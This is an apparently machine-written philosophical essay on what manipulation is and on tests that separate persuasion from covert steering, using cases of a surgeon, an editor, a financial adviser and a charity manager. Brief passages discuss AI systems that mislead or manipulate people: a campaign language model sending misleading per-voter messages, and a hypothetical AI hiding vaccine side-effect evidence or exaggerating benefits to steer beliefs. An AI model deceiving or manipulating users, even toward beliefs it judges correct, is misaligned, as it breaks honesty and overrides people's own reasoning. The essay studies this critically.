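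*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives the example of a doctor who thinks an expensive treatment would be wasted on a ninety-year-old patient with at most six months to live. When she insists on having it, he tells her that 10 percent of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do, and she decides it's too risky. Both figures are true and mean the same thing, but his wording works only as long as she doesn't notice how much it affected her.

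Manipulation doesn't seem to require hiding anything. A teenager who nags for a new phone does so openly, and most people would call nagging manipulative. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions even when they influence people openly, but the teenager's parents know exactly what he wants. Political advertising can also be manipulative when its purpose is obvious. In 1964, Lyndon Johnson's campaign showed a small child counting petals just before a nuclear explosion, and suggested that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a war. As Noggle points out, viewers could easily tell that the advertisement was meant to win votes.

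Defenders of the hidden-influence view can also deny that open cases are manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum class them as either coercion or persuasion, perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. But nagging is neither, because it offers no new reason after the first request and threatens nothing worse than more nagging. Hiding an influence makes it harder to resist, so there is good reason to worry about covert steering in particular, but manipulation seems to include some open influence too.

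### Trickery

Claudia Mills suggested in 1995 that a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones, knowing that they are bad. Robert Noggle's 1996 account is broader. He thinks that a manipulator tries to make someone's state of mind fall short of the ideals for states of that kind:

- A belief should be true and relevant to the situation.
- Attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice.
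- An emotion should suit the situation.
- A desire should fit what the person believes they have reason to do.

Shakespeare's Iago violates most of these ideals at once when he leads Othello to believe that his wife is unfaithful, makes him wildly jealous, and gets him to fixate on a dropped handkerchief. Anne Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but adds that manipulation typically makes people fall short of the ideals in ways that aren't in their own interest.

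Noggle judges the victim's state of mind by the manipulator's ideals. This follows how we think about lying, since someone who says something false isn't lying if they believe it. On this view, if the charity's manager sincerely thinks that asking for money is shameful, she doesn't manipulate the staff by making them ashamed.

Werner imagines a racist school principal who speaks with elaborate condescension to a student from an oppressed group, because he thinks she ought to feel afraid and know her place. The account implies that he isn't manipulating her, since by his own ideals he is improving her state of mind. Werner also imagines Egon, who believes that other people's ideal condition is whatever suits Egon. The account implies that Egon can't manipulate anybody for his own benefit. Werner concludes that the account can't stay neutral about whether the influencer's ideals are sound.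 Some philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use objective standards instead. They can then say the principal manipulates the student, but they have to explain how much fear or guilt a situation calls for, and reasonable people often disagree about that.

Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out people who mean well. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. He wants them to eat salad and isn't trying to make them choose badly, so if they choose it for no good reason, that is a side effect.

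### Pressure

Nagging makes more sense as a kind of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who described the patient taking a drug to stay on good terms with his doctor, placed manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver considered an incentive coercive rather than manipulative when it is so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it.

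Iago is a problem for the view that manipulation is a kind of pressure, because he puts no pressure on Othello. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Even that claim may be too broad, because some pressure doesn't seem manipulative. If the charity's staff say that they will look for other jobs unless their pay goes up, and they mean it, they are putting pressure on the manager, but few people would call it manipulative.

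Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition handles both problems. He held that people manipulate by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness in the other person. Iago deceives, the nagging teenager relies on his parents' limited patience, and the staff who threaten to leave do neither. The definition doesn't explain why we use one word for two such different things.

In a 2025 book, Noggle argued that both kinds of manipulation work by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads people into a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets them to give in against their own better judgement. This account fits an exhausted parent who buys the phone and regrets it, but it fits Klenk's example of Taylor less well. Taylor hates drinking, but he lives in a fraternity house in an expensive city and feels he must drink with the others to keep his cheap room. If the rent matters more to him than a few unpleasant evenings,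 he may be making the right decision.

Others have stopped looking for a common factor. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen think that manipulation has a cluster of typical features, such as deceptiveness and playing on weaknesses, none of which is essential. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that an approximate definition is enough for making law. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) offers one: influence that doesn't respect its victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This definition rightly counts both the doctor's choice of figures and Iago's lies as manipulation, but people who dispute a case will also disagree about what respect requires.

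### Manipulating with good reasons

All these definitions assume that something is wrong with what the manipulator offers. Gorin argues that people can also manipulate with sound arguments. In his example, Candidate Green runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which most of her voters oppose. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively whether or not she supports them, and wins. Gorin adds that these policies may even be the right ones, which would give her voters good reasons for choosing her.

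Green's campaign is a less clear example than Gorin needs. Her arguments are good, but she plays down the one subject that would have changed many people's votes, which looks like agenda control. Gorin's other example avoids this problem. A man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months, and prepares by giving you sensible advice and saying only true things. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man manipulated you throughout, though you might instead say he was only preparing to.

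Gorin later described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The manipulator doesn't adjust the influence to what the other person has reason to do, although it may happen to point that way. In 2025, Massimo Renzo developed a related view. He argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Unlike the older idea that manipulation bypasses reason, this view accounts for the fact that manipulators often need their victims to think. Iago's plan, for example, depended on Othello's ability to draw conclusions.

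The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it isn't clear which reasons count. Another of Gorin's politicians is an unbeliever who quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The voters are responding sensibly if we judge by what they know, since his quoting is evidence that he shares their faith, but not if we judge by the facts.

Klenk focuses instead on how the influencer chooses a method. A persuader chooses one because it will help the other person see their reasons, while a manipulator uses whatever works and doesn't care whether it reveals any reasons. Klenk calls this negligence, but "indifference" is a better word, because a manipulator may plan with great care. He compares it to bullshit, which Harry Frankfurt describes as talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

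On Klenk's account, influencers manipulate if they would have used the same method even if it hadn't revealed reasons, whereas a persuader would have chosen a different method. The doctor with his 10 percent figure, the cafeteria manager and the nagging teenager would all have done so, as would a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes. Klenk can therefore explain the open, well-meant and truthful cases that are counterexamples to the other definitions.

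Klenk's view also has odd results. Suppose two charity managers show their staff the same honest accounts. One does so because the figures bear on the pay claim. The other does so because she expects them to persuade her staff, and she would have talked about loyalty if the charity had been rich. On Klenk's view, only the second manipulates her staff, although both groups receive the same evidence and can check it in the same way. That may be a fair judgement of her, but it gives her staff no reason to doubt their conclusion. Klenk's definition also covers a great deal of flirting and much of what parents say to small children. He accepts this, and says that whether such manipulation is wrong depends on the context.

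### Omitting a topic and cultivating a want

Suppose the charity has an £80,000 reserve, which the staff have all read about in the annual report. The manager believes pay matters more to them than anything else on her list, but she fills every staff meeting with the roof, the rota and the new website. Everything she says is true. The staff would remember the reserve if somebody asked, but nobody does, and after a few months they rarely think about pay. At another charity, the manager talks about loyalty for years, until her staff no longer want to ask for more pay.

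| Definition | Filling meetings with other topics | Years of talk about loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative if the staff couldn't easily notice what she is doing | Doubtful: they hear every speech, though they may not notice the cumulative effect |
| Causing false beliefs | Not manipulative | Not manipulative unless she says or implies something false |
| Trickery, using all of Noggle's ideals | Manipulative, because she draws attention away from what she thinks matters most to them | Manipulative if she thinks that asking is nothing to be ashamed of |
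| Pressure | Not manipulative | Manipulative while asking would cost them her good opinion; less clear once they don't want to ask |
| Deception or playing on a weakness | Manipulative only if changing the subject counts as either | Manipulative if she exploits their need for approval |
| Failure to track reasons | Manipulative, because she deliberately keeps an important reason out of their minds | Manipulative if she means the shame to work whether or not the charity can afford a rise |
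| Indifference | Manipulative, because she chooses topics only for their effect | Manipulative if she would have said anything that kept them quiet |

The two rows about belief and trickery show why Noggle's ideal for attention is useful. The first manager has deliberately arranged how much her staff think about each subject, and the fault lies there, even though they have no false beliefs.

The same goes for the viewer whose overall rating of President Carter fell after a week of stories about defence, although she hadn't changed her mind about his record. If the programme's editor thought she gave defence the right weight before, and ran the stories to damage Carter, he has moved her away from what he considers the right balance, so on Noggle's account he has manipulated her. If he thought she gave defence too little weight, the same broadcasts are an honest attempt to get her to take it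 seriously.

Leaving out something true and relevant is therefore not always manipulation. A chair who is short of time can drop the items she considers least important. Noggle's ideal allows this, but it rules out dropping an item because it matters to people and might lead them to a decision she doesn't want. Evidence that she did this would have to include something about her own priorities, such as an email in which she calls pay "the one they really care about".

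Changing the order of votes is harder to classify. The manager made the committee choose between the bonus and the roof first so that the reserve would win, but didn't give anybody a faulty belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle separates such "situational" manipulation from the "psychological" kind, using a story of Rudinow's. A man named Smith wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him, but the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower until the police talk him down, bring him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight. He has tricked the police about his state of mind, but the officer knows what he is doing and now has little choice.

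Noggle compares psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap. A trap closes off options, but getting somebody into it often takes a trick. It seems best to keep calling control over the order of votes agenda control, and to call it manipulation as well when the chair misleads people about why she chose that order. She may be able to mislead them without lying. The political theorist Andrew Sabl points out that politicians can give the public so much procedural detail that most people can't follow what is happening.

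Some accounts of manipulation have difficulty with wants that are cultivated over time. The pressure view, for example, explains why the staff keep quiet in the first year, when asking would upset the manager. It can't easily explain their silence in the fifth year, when they have come to agree with her and would feel no pressure if she left the room. Noggle's ideals still apply then, because an emotion that the manager considers unwarranted doesn't become warranted just because it lasts.

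### Does manipulation require an intention?

By the fifth year the manager may no longer need to talk about loyalty. New staff learn from their colleagues that decent people don't ask about money, and those colleagues aren't trying to get anything out of them. Lukes counts unconscious and institutional effects as power, so long as the powerful could have acted differently, but most definitions of manipulation require somebody to have an aim.

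Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two versions of that requirement. The general version requires only that a manipulator be able to form intentions. The specific version requires a particular intention, such as the aim, in Noggle's account, of making somebody's state of mind fall short of an ideal. To support the general version, they cite a strange apology that the philosopher Marcia Baron made up, in which someone says sorry for manipulating you but adds that they didn't mean to and didn't realise they were doing it.

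Baron thinks a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how they get that person to do it. The manipulator needn't be aware of this. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan never consciously intends this, but Manne thinks the presents may still be manipulative.

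Requiring a specific aim would exclude Joan, and perhaps young children, who can be very manipulative before they are capable of complicated intentions. It also causes trouble with organisations and software. Noggle points out that dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement. If half of them believe its message and half don't, it is hard to say whose view decides whether it is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that tries out different versions of a website and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. It might end up with the same techniques that a skilled manipulator would choose, although nobody had intended them. The lack of intent would not make the website's users any better off. A strict requirement would also reward organisations for not finding out how their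 methods work.

If manipulation required no intention at all, fashions, accents and a childhood among people who never mentioned money could all count as manipulation. We would lose Debnam's distinction between someone who deliberately influences people and a custom that happens to affect them, and we could no longer say whom to hold to account.

Klenk's indifference view falls between these positions. On this view, a manipulator must choose a means of influence but need not want to mislead anyone. Joan is manipulative if she gives presents because they get a response and doesn't care whether they give her relatives any reason to visit. Trustees are too if they keep advertising the charity's jobs as a vocation because the people who reply rarely ask for a pay rise. They may never have thought about whether the adverts mislead anyone, and on this view that failure is what makes them manipulative.

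On Klenk's view, not everything that Lukes counts as power is manipulation. Nobody chose the charity's ten-day rule for its effect on night workers, so the rule isn't manipulative, however much it disadvantages them. The new staff who learn not to ask are a mixed case. Their colleagues aren't manipulating them, but the manager is still responsible for starting the custom.

Indifference is harder to define for an algorithm, which doesn't care about anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulative results, and another is to say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. Klenk's test could also be applied without knowing anyone's thoughts, because it depends on what the influencer would have done in other circumstances. Someone could give the trustees an advert that is more informative but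 attracts fewer undemanding applicants, and see which one they keep. An engineer could run the same comparison on the algorithm. It is difficult to agree on which messages reveal reasons, though, and Klenk admits that this part of his account needs more work.

### Is manipulation always wrong?

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence. Allen Wood argues that moral arguments should point to facts about what somebody did, and that words like "manipulation" are more useful if they name such facts. Jongepier and Klenk illustrate his point with social media. If someone asks what is wrong with it, "it manipulates people" sounds like an informative answer. It would be much less informative if "manipulates" meant "influences wrongly".

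Hardly anyone thinks manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Philosophers who accept that the interrogator acts rightly still disagree about whether the manipulation counts against what he does.

- On one view, manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong: it always counts against an action, though other considerations can outweigh it. The interrogator was justified, but he should have used an honest method if one would have worked as well.
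- On another view, it is *prima facie* wrong: we should presume that it is wrong, but the presumption can disappear completely. The interrogator then has no reason to prefer an honest method.
- Baron combines the two. The presumption disappears in some settings, such as a feint in sport or a play that works on the audience's emotions. Elsewhere manipulation counts against an action, but may be outweighed.

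Baron's position fits ordinary judgements best. Few people think a footballer should apologise for misleading the goalkeeper by looking the wrong way before a penalty, but a friend who guilt-trips us into doing something sensible probably does owe us an apology.

Gorin describes a doctor who words the odds to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits her own considered judgement. He thinks this is manipulation but not wrong at all, because the depression stops her from responding properly to reasons and the doctor is steering her towards what she has good reason to do. This is plausible for that patient, but it would be a dangerous rule for doctors in general, who might too easily conclude that patients who disagree with them aren't responding to reasons.

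Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is not inherently wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. This doesn't quite establish his conclusion, since every case might still contain some wrong-making feature, even if the feature differs from case to case. To establish it, he needs a case with no such feature. The small manoeuvres that people use to calm someone's insecurities and make conversation easier may be such cases, but only if they count as manipulation. A narrower definition would exclude them, so the dispute is partly about what the word means.

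People also disagree about why manipulation is wrong when it is. Sunstein (2025) argues in *Evaluating Manipulation* that it is wrong because it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, and because it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. Harm to the victim can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. She benefits, and he is helping her carry out her own decision. Most people would still think it better if he could have done it honestly.

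Mills's account of manipulators may explain why. She wrote that they treat reasons as "causal levers", choosing whichever will move the other person. The friend treats the woman this way, although for her sake. Renzo similarly says that a well-meaning manipulator adopts the other person's happiness as his goal but doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Sophie Gibert, by contrast, argues that manipulation is never wrong as such, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. She would have to say which right the friend infringed, or accept that he did nothing wrong.

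The charity's manager could face a similar choice. Suppose that a pay rise really would close the night shelter, and she makes the staff feel guilty about asking for one because that is quicker than taking them through the accounts. They reach the decision they would have reached anyway and lose nothing by it. She has done nothing wrong if manipulation is wrong only when it does harm, but she has if it is wrong because it treats people as objects to be controlled. In that case, her conduct is harder to excuse because she could have shown them the accounts.

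## Which tests separate persuasion from covert steering?

A definition of manipulation that depends on the manager's aims is of limited use to the charity's staff, because they can't read her mind. They may know only that she made them feel guilty about a pay rise and never showed them the accounts. They need questions they can answer from what they have seen or could find out. Philosophers and political theorists have proposed some questions about manipulation in general and others better suited to covert steering, in which someone moves people towards an end that they don't know about and couldn't easily discover.

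One question is unlikely to be enough, because manipulation may have no feature common to every case. To see which cases each test gets wrong, we can try six tests on the same five:

- A surgeon tells a patient that 90 percent of people survive an operation. She thinks he should have it, and expects this to sound better than saying that 10 percent die.
- The editor of a town's only newspaper never commissions a story about the metal-plating works that discharges waste into the river. The works is his biggest advertiser.
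- A music teacher takes a class of twelve-year-olds who have to be there, and brings some of them to love music.
- A health department puts up posters of a diseased lung. Smokers already know that smoking causes disease, so the picture tells them nothing new.
- A financial adviser describes five savings accounts accurately, but always lists first the one from a bank that pays her. That account pays 3.8 percent and the best of the others pays 4.3 percent, a difference of £100 a year on £20,000. Her clients don't know about the payment.

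Most people would probably accept the teacher and the poster, object to the editor and the adviser, and hesitate over the surgeon.

### Could the influencer do it openly?

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people should choose principles of justice that they could accept if everyone knew about them. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein turned this into a rule that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it couldn't or wouldn't defend publicly to its own citizens. They wanted the rule to limit "nudges", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as deliberate, subtle and non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices.

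Influence passes the publicity test if the influencer could disclose it and it would still work once people knew about it. The health department can say that it chose a shocking picture to put people off smoking, and smokers will still find the picture shocking. The music teacher can tell her pupils that she wants them to love music. But the editor could hardly admit in print that he ignores the plating works because it advertises with him, and if he did, readers would look elsewhere for news about the river. The adviser's clients would take less notice of the first item on her list if they knew why it was there.

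The surgeon is harder to judge. She could probably defend her wording to the patient by saying that the operation is his best chance and she didn't want to frighten him. But this would draw his attention to the other 10 percent, and the wording might lose its effect. The judgment also depends on how specific her disclosure has to be. A leaflet in the waiting room might say that doctors here describe risks in encouraging terms. A patient could read it, approve, and still not notice when his own surgeon does it ten minutes later.

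People can pass the publicity test and still treat others unfairly if their methods don't depend on secrecy. Noggle points out that if gerrymandering (redrawing electoral districts to win more seats) is manipulative, it seems to remain so when a political party does it openly. The party can publish the map and even its reasons, and it will still win the same seats. The test can also condemn harmless secrets, such as a surprise party, which works only if the guest doesn't know about it.

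### Does the speaker accept the reasons?

Claudia Mills's idea that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones suggests testing whether speakers sincerely believe in the reasons they give. Keith Dowding's stricter conditions in *Power and persuasion* (2016) concern both the persuader's intentions and whether the persuader and audience share reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conditions rule out appeals to reasons that the persuader doesn't accept and to emotions that the persuader doesn't share. Dowding concedes that perhaps no actual persuasion fully meets them.

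People tolerate a fair amount of insincerity. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, 2024) gives the examples of a lawyer who tells the jury she is confident they will find her client innocent, and a teacher who tells a struggling pupil he is confident she can master the subject. We expect lawyers and teachers to say this whether or not they are confident, and we take that into account.

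The music teacher passes if she loves music, but she fails if she fakes her enthusiasm because the school needs an orchestra, even though her pupils might love music just as much. Health officials who find lung disease frightening pass too. The surgeon thinks a 90 percent survival rate is a good reason to operate, and the adviser believes everything she says about the five accounts, so both pass. The test doesn't apply to the editor, who hasn't given any reasons.

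The adviser's case shows that the sincerity test's main weakness is its failure to cover selection. Someone who sincerely holds seven reasons against a plan and three for it can mention only the three and still pass. Fanatics also pass, because they believe what they say.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that criteria based on intentions also work poorly when an AI system itself manipulates people. Tarsney describes a political campaign that has a language model write a separate text message to each voter. Some messages may be misleading even though nobody on the campaign staff intends this or even knows about them.

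### Would the person endorse the result?

Tarsney wanted a standard for AI-generated text that didn't depend on what a machine believes or intends, so he judges statements by their effect on the people who receive them. He calls a statement manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move people further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where they have been shown all the available relevant information and have had enough time to think, given the difficulty of the choice. He defines deceptive statements the same way, but with beliefs in place of choices.

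Tarsney makes the conditions only semi-ideal so that it is possible, or nearly possible, to put real people in them, and he doesn't assume that those people reason well. He also decided against judging people's beliefs and choices by what is objectively rational or good. An AI system that followed such a standard might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to maintain people's correct belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise. Tarsney doesn't think we should accept this from AI systems now or in the foreseeable future, because developers or regulators would in effect be promoting their own beliefs and values.

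Suppose the surgeon's patient puts his chance of survival at 80 percent, but would put it at 85 percent after reading everything and thinking about it for a week. If the surgeon's confident manner raises his estimate to 84 percent, it moves closer to his considered view. If she raises it to 95 percent, it goes from 5 points below that view to 10 points above it. Under Tarsney's definition, her statement would then be deceptive, even though it moved his estimate in the right direction.

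For choices, the test compares what people do because of the influence with what they would have done without it. A client picks the 3.8 percent account because it comes first, when she would otherwise have picked the 4.3 percent one. With full information and enough time, she would think this a worse choice, so the adviser fails the test. Tarsney asks what people would endorse for themselves in their actual situation, because well-informed people sometimes have different reasons for acting. For example, a client who already knew everything would not need to ring other banks, but she might well advise her less informed self to do so.

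The surgeon passes the test if the patient would still choose the operation after hearing both figures and taking a week to decide. The poster passes for smokers who want to quit. But a smoker who has read about the risks and calmly decided that the pleasure is worth them could complain that the picture moves him away from his own considered choice.

Tarsney's test is hard to apply to the editor because it measures how far a statement moves people, and silence may leave them where they were. Tarsney counts output of any length as a statement, so we could treat a year's newspapers as one. Readers who trust the paper may take its silence as a sign that the river is clean. But Tarsney defines available information as what is available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. If nobody has tested the river because nobody ever raised the question, even fully informed readers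 would have no evidence against the works, and the editor would pass. The test can therefore miss agenda control that prevents people from gathering evidence.

The test is also less reliable when influence changes what someone wants. A pupil who now loves the cello will probably endorse that love however much information she gets, but someone indoctrinated to approve of their new desires may endorse them too. And because Tarsney judges outcomes rather than methods, tricking someone into a choice they would have endorsed anyway passes the test.

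In principle, researchers could run the test as an experiment. They would record what people believe or choose before and after reading an AI system's output, and what they endorse in conditions as close to semi-ideal as possible. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. Since developers can easily produce many variants of each model, he thinks the experiment is unrealistic at scale.

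### Where does the trust come from?

People who have plenty of information and time still have to decide whom to believe, and the people with power over them may have taught them whom to believe. The philosopher Bernard Williams considered this problem in societies where disadvantaged people accept that their position is just. In *Truth and truthfulness* (2002), he describes how such people might come to question it:

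1. They believe that the distribution of power and advantages is basically just.
2. They realise that they believe this only because members of the more powerful group trained them to.
3. They notice that these instructors have the authority to teach it only if the system is just.
4. They find that they can explain why the instructors believe in their own authority without supposing that the system is just.

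They then have no reason to take the instructors' word for it, and the teaching starts to look like a method of control. They can conclude this without first having a correct theory of justice.

Williams's test is whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He doesn't reject every belief that power has caused. He accepts that good teachers exercise power, and calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction". One could object that he confuses the cause of a belief with its truth, since children also learn geography from people who have power over them, and what they learn is mostly true. Williams replies that teachers have no obvious reason to teach geography unless it is probably true, and that the lessons themselves suggest other ways of finding it out.

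For everyday influence, we can use a narrower version of this test and ask whether the influencer's own power produced people's belief that the influencer deserves their trust. The surgeon's patient trusts her partly because an independent body licensed her. Smokers can learn about lung disease from doctors who don't work for the health department. Pupils have to attend the music lessons, but they can hear for themselves whether they like the music. The editor comes closest to failing, because people in a town with one newspaper judge its honesty largely by what it prints.

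The adviser passes this narrow test. Her clients trust her because she passed her professional exams and answers to a regulator. Those are good reasons, and she exploits that trust. She would fail the test under Williams's broader question, because clients who learned about the payment would stop believing that she puts the best account first. But that version of the test is very similar to the publicity test.

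In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Williams says that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power. People also have to use their other beliefs to judge how they came to hold a particular belief. He saw that almost anything would pass the test if they used only their current beliefs, and that the test would add little if an observer judged from an entirely external point of view. He therefore imagines people starting from their own beliefs and criticising them step by step, often because of some influence from outside their society. In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey explains that Williams needs to consider what people would accept if they weren't subject to force, because their actual acceptance may be a product of power.

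Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the test is in tension with Williams's aim of deriving political norms from practices inherent in political life. That tension is a problem for a theory of when states are legitimate, but we can still use the test to judge a newspaper or a manager.

### Whose interests does it serve?

According to Noggle, Robert Goodin proposed in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) that we ask whether the interference is deceptive and whether it goes against people's "putative will", meaning what they would have decided without it. Anne Barnhill's account of manipulation refers instead to people's self-interest. These standards can give different answers. When the poster stops a smoker from buying cigarettes, it goes against what he was about to do but probably benefits his health. The adviser goes against both the client's putative will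 and her interests, because she would otherwise have chosen the better account. The editor's readers may go on letting their children swim in the river.

A test based only on people's will would rule out honest persuasion, because successful persuasion changes what people were going to do. Goodin avoids this by also requiring deception, but Noggle objects that some manipulation isn't deceptive, such as exploiting people's tendency to follow the crowd ("social proof"). A test based only on people's good would allow well-meaning manipulation. It would also require somebody to decide what is good for other people, which Tarsney was trying to avoid.

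Neither version works well when people's wants have changed over time. Once the charity's staff have learned to find pay claims shameful, they intend to keep quiet, so another speech about loyalty doesn't go against their putative will. The test would also give different results for the adviser from year to year. Whenever the sponsor happened to offer the best rate, she would do her clients no harm, though she would have put its account first whatever the rate. The interest test therefore measures harm better than it measures steering.

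### Can people find and raise what is missing?

Alan Ware's definition of manipulation includes withholding information, but everyone leaves something out. A test of contestability is whether people can find the missing information and bring it up.

Williams discusses the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn's model of free speech, which compares democratic debate to a town meeting. The chairman regulates who speaks so that "everything worth saying shall be said". Critics objected that this assumes people already agree on what the meeting is about, when one purpose of political protest is to change the agenda. Similarly, if the charity's staff could only comment on the items their manager had listed, they might discuss the roof freely but never get to discuss pay. To pass the test, the manager has to let them add an item.

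The surgeon passes, because the patient can work out that 10 percent of people die and ask her about it. Smokers can easily find other views about smoking, and pupils can listen to other music and give up their lessons later. The adviser passes only in part, because her clients can compare all five interest rates but can't easily discover the payment. Readers of the local paper could write in about the river, but they don't know there is anything to write about, and the editor chooses which letters to print.

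Tarsney considers a suggestion by Evans and colleagues that users could ask an AI system whether they would change their minds after researching a topic for a day, or whether an impartial auditor would call its last statement misleading. He thinks this is useful but not sufficient. People who receive advertisements or campaign messages often can't reply. A capable system might also discourage questions by building unwarranted trust, and unwary users might never think to ask.

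He therefore proposes that people get the missing context without having to ask for it. "Defensive systems", which are AI systems trained to detect misleading statements, would add relevant information to AI-generated content. Laws or norms could also require the content to come with a record of the exact model, the prompt and the full unedited output. This would help voters who receive a selectively edited message. But whoever trained the defensive system would influence what counted as relevant context, and so would have a good deal of agenda control. Tarsney recognises part of this danger and says the law should require such systems only if there are very strong assurances that their training is politically neutral, for example because the human feedback came from a random sample of the population.

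Even freely available information may not reach anyone. Williams says messages compete for attention and cancel each other out, and people may notice them for reasons unrelated to their truth. A more realistic test than availability is therefore whether an ordinary reader would have any reason to look for the information. If the plating works' discharge figures were on page 140 of an official register, the editor could say that any reader was free to look them up, even if an ordinary reader had no reason to.

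### The five cases compared

| Test | Surgeon | Editor | Teacher | Poster | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Unclear: the wording might not work if she explained it | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Sincerity | Passes | No verdict: he gives no reasons | Passes if she loves music | Passes | Passes |
| Informed endorsement | Passes if the patient would still have the operation | Fails if the facts about the river are public and readers take silence as reassurance | Passes, but she helped to form the tastes that pupils judge by | Passes for smokers who want to stop | Fails when another account is better |
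| Independence | Passes | Doubtful: there is no other local paper | Passes | Passes | Passes on the narrow version |
| Interest | Passes if the operation is good for the patient | Fails | Passes | Passes on health, fails on what smokers were about to do | Fails when another account is better |
| Contestability | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails on the payment |

Nobody fails the sincerity test, because everyone in these cases either stays silent or says what they believe. The poster's results would change if the lung belonged to someone with a disease that smoking doesn't cause and the officials knew this. They would then fail on sincerity and publicity, even if the poster improved smokers' health.

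### Nudges and unavoidable framing

The surgeon might reply that she has to word the odds somehow. Some defenders of nudges argue this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A doctor has to give the survival rate, the death rate or both, and if she gives both, one has to come first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. If they will influence people whatever they do, it is hard to see why choosing the influence deliberately should be manipulative.

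The encyclopedia's reply is an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. Another passenger is a rival for the same job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, to make him late. Jones had to bump into some people anyway, but that obviously doesn't excuse what he did to his rival.

This shows that people can't justify doing something on purpose merely because they would have done something like it by accident. It doesn't show that choosing a frame is always wrong. Another passenger might feel the train lurch and deliberately lean towards an adult instead of a small child, and nobody would object. Both passengers choose whom to bump, but Jones does it to harm his rival.

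The same goes for the adviser. She has to put some account first, and could rank the accounts by interest rate, alphabetically or at random. If she tells her clients she ranks by interest rate, they can sensibly go on using her list, but if she tells them she ranks by who pays her, they have good reason to ignore the order. The fact that every order influences clients to some extent doesn't excuse her for choosing one she has to hide.

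The surgeon can give both figures and explain that people often react differently to them. She still has to say one first, but the patient can now allow for that. If time is short and he is frightened, she may reasonably start with the survival rate, and she should be willing to tell him why if he asks.

Even plain information can steer people. The encyclopedia mentions that nutrition labels might lead shoppers to choose food for their health instead of its taste. The officials who require the labels can state this aim openly, and shoppers can still ignore the figures. Many other nudges rely on mental processes that people don't notice, and philosophers haven't agreed on which of these processes make a nudge manipulative. Until they do, it seems more practical to judge a nudge by whether officials could disclose it and whether people could object to it.

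### Which tests work best together?

Contestability is the best of the six tests for agenda control. A right to add items and have them heard would have stopped the charity's manager from keeping pay off the agenda. The publicity test would catch her only if she needed secrecy. A chair who chooses the order of votes to suit herself might announce the order and her reasons in advance and still get her way. Contestability also requires that objections have some chance of changing the result, since a voter in a gerrymandered district can complain about the published map without any effect.

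Shaping what people want is harder to detect. Suppose the manager sincerely believes that asking for money is disloyal, and has said so openly for five years. The staff could put pay on the agenda tomorrow, but they don't want to, and they would say they agree with her. The independence test is the most useful one here. If the staff learned only from their manager that she is a good judge of what loyalty requires, their agreement is little evidence that she is right.

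Informed endorsement can help too, as long as the information includes some experience of other people's views, as Dean would get from a week at the hostel. The music teacher's pupils get this kind of comparison anyway, because they hear other music and meet people who don't care for the cello.

The best combination of tests is publicity, contestability and independence. The editor and the adviser fail the first two, while the manager who taught her staff to be ashamed may fail only independence. The teacher and the poster pass all three, as does the surgeon if she gives both figures. The evidence is also fairly easy to get, because we can find out what the influencer has disclosed, whether people can add an item or get an answer, and where else they can check what they hear.

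Informed endorsement comes closest to what we want to know, but it takes so much work to measure that it is better suited to occasional checks on a sample of people. The interest test helps show how much harm an influence does, and sincerity matters when we decide how much to blame someone.

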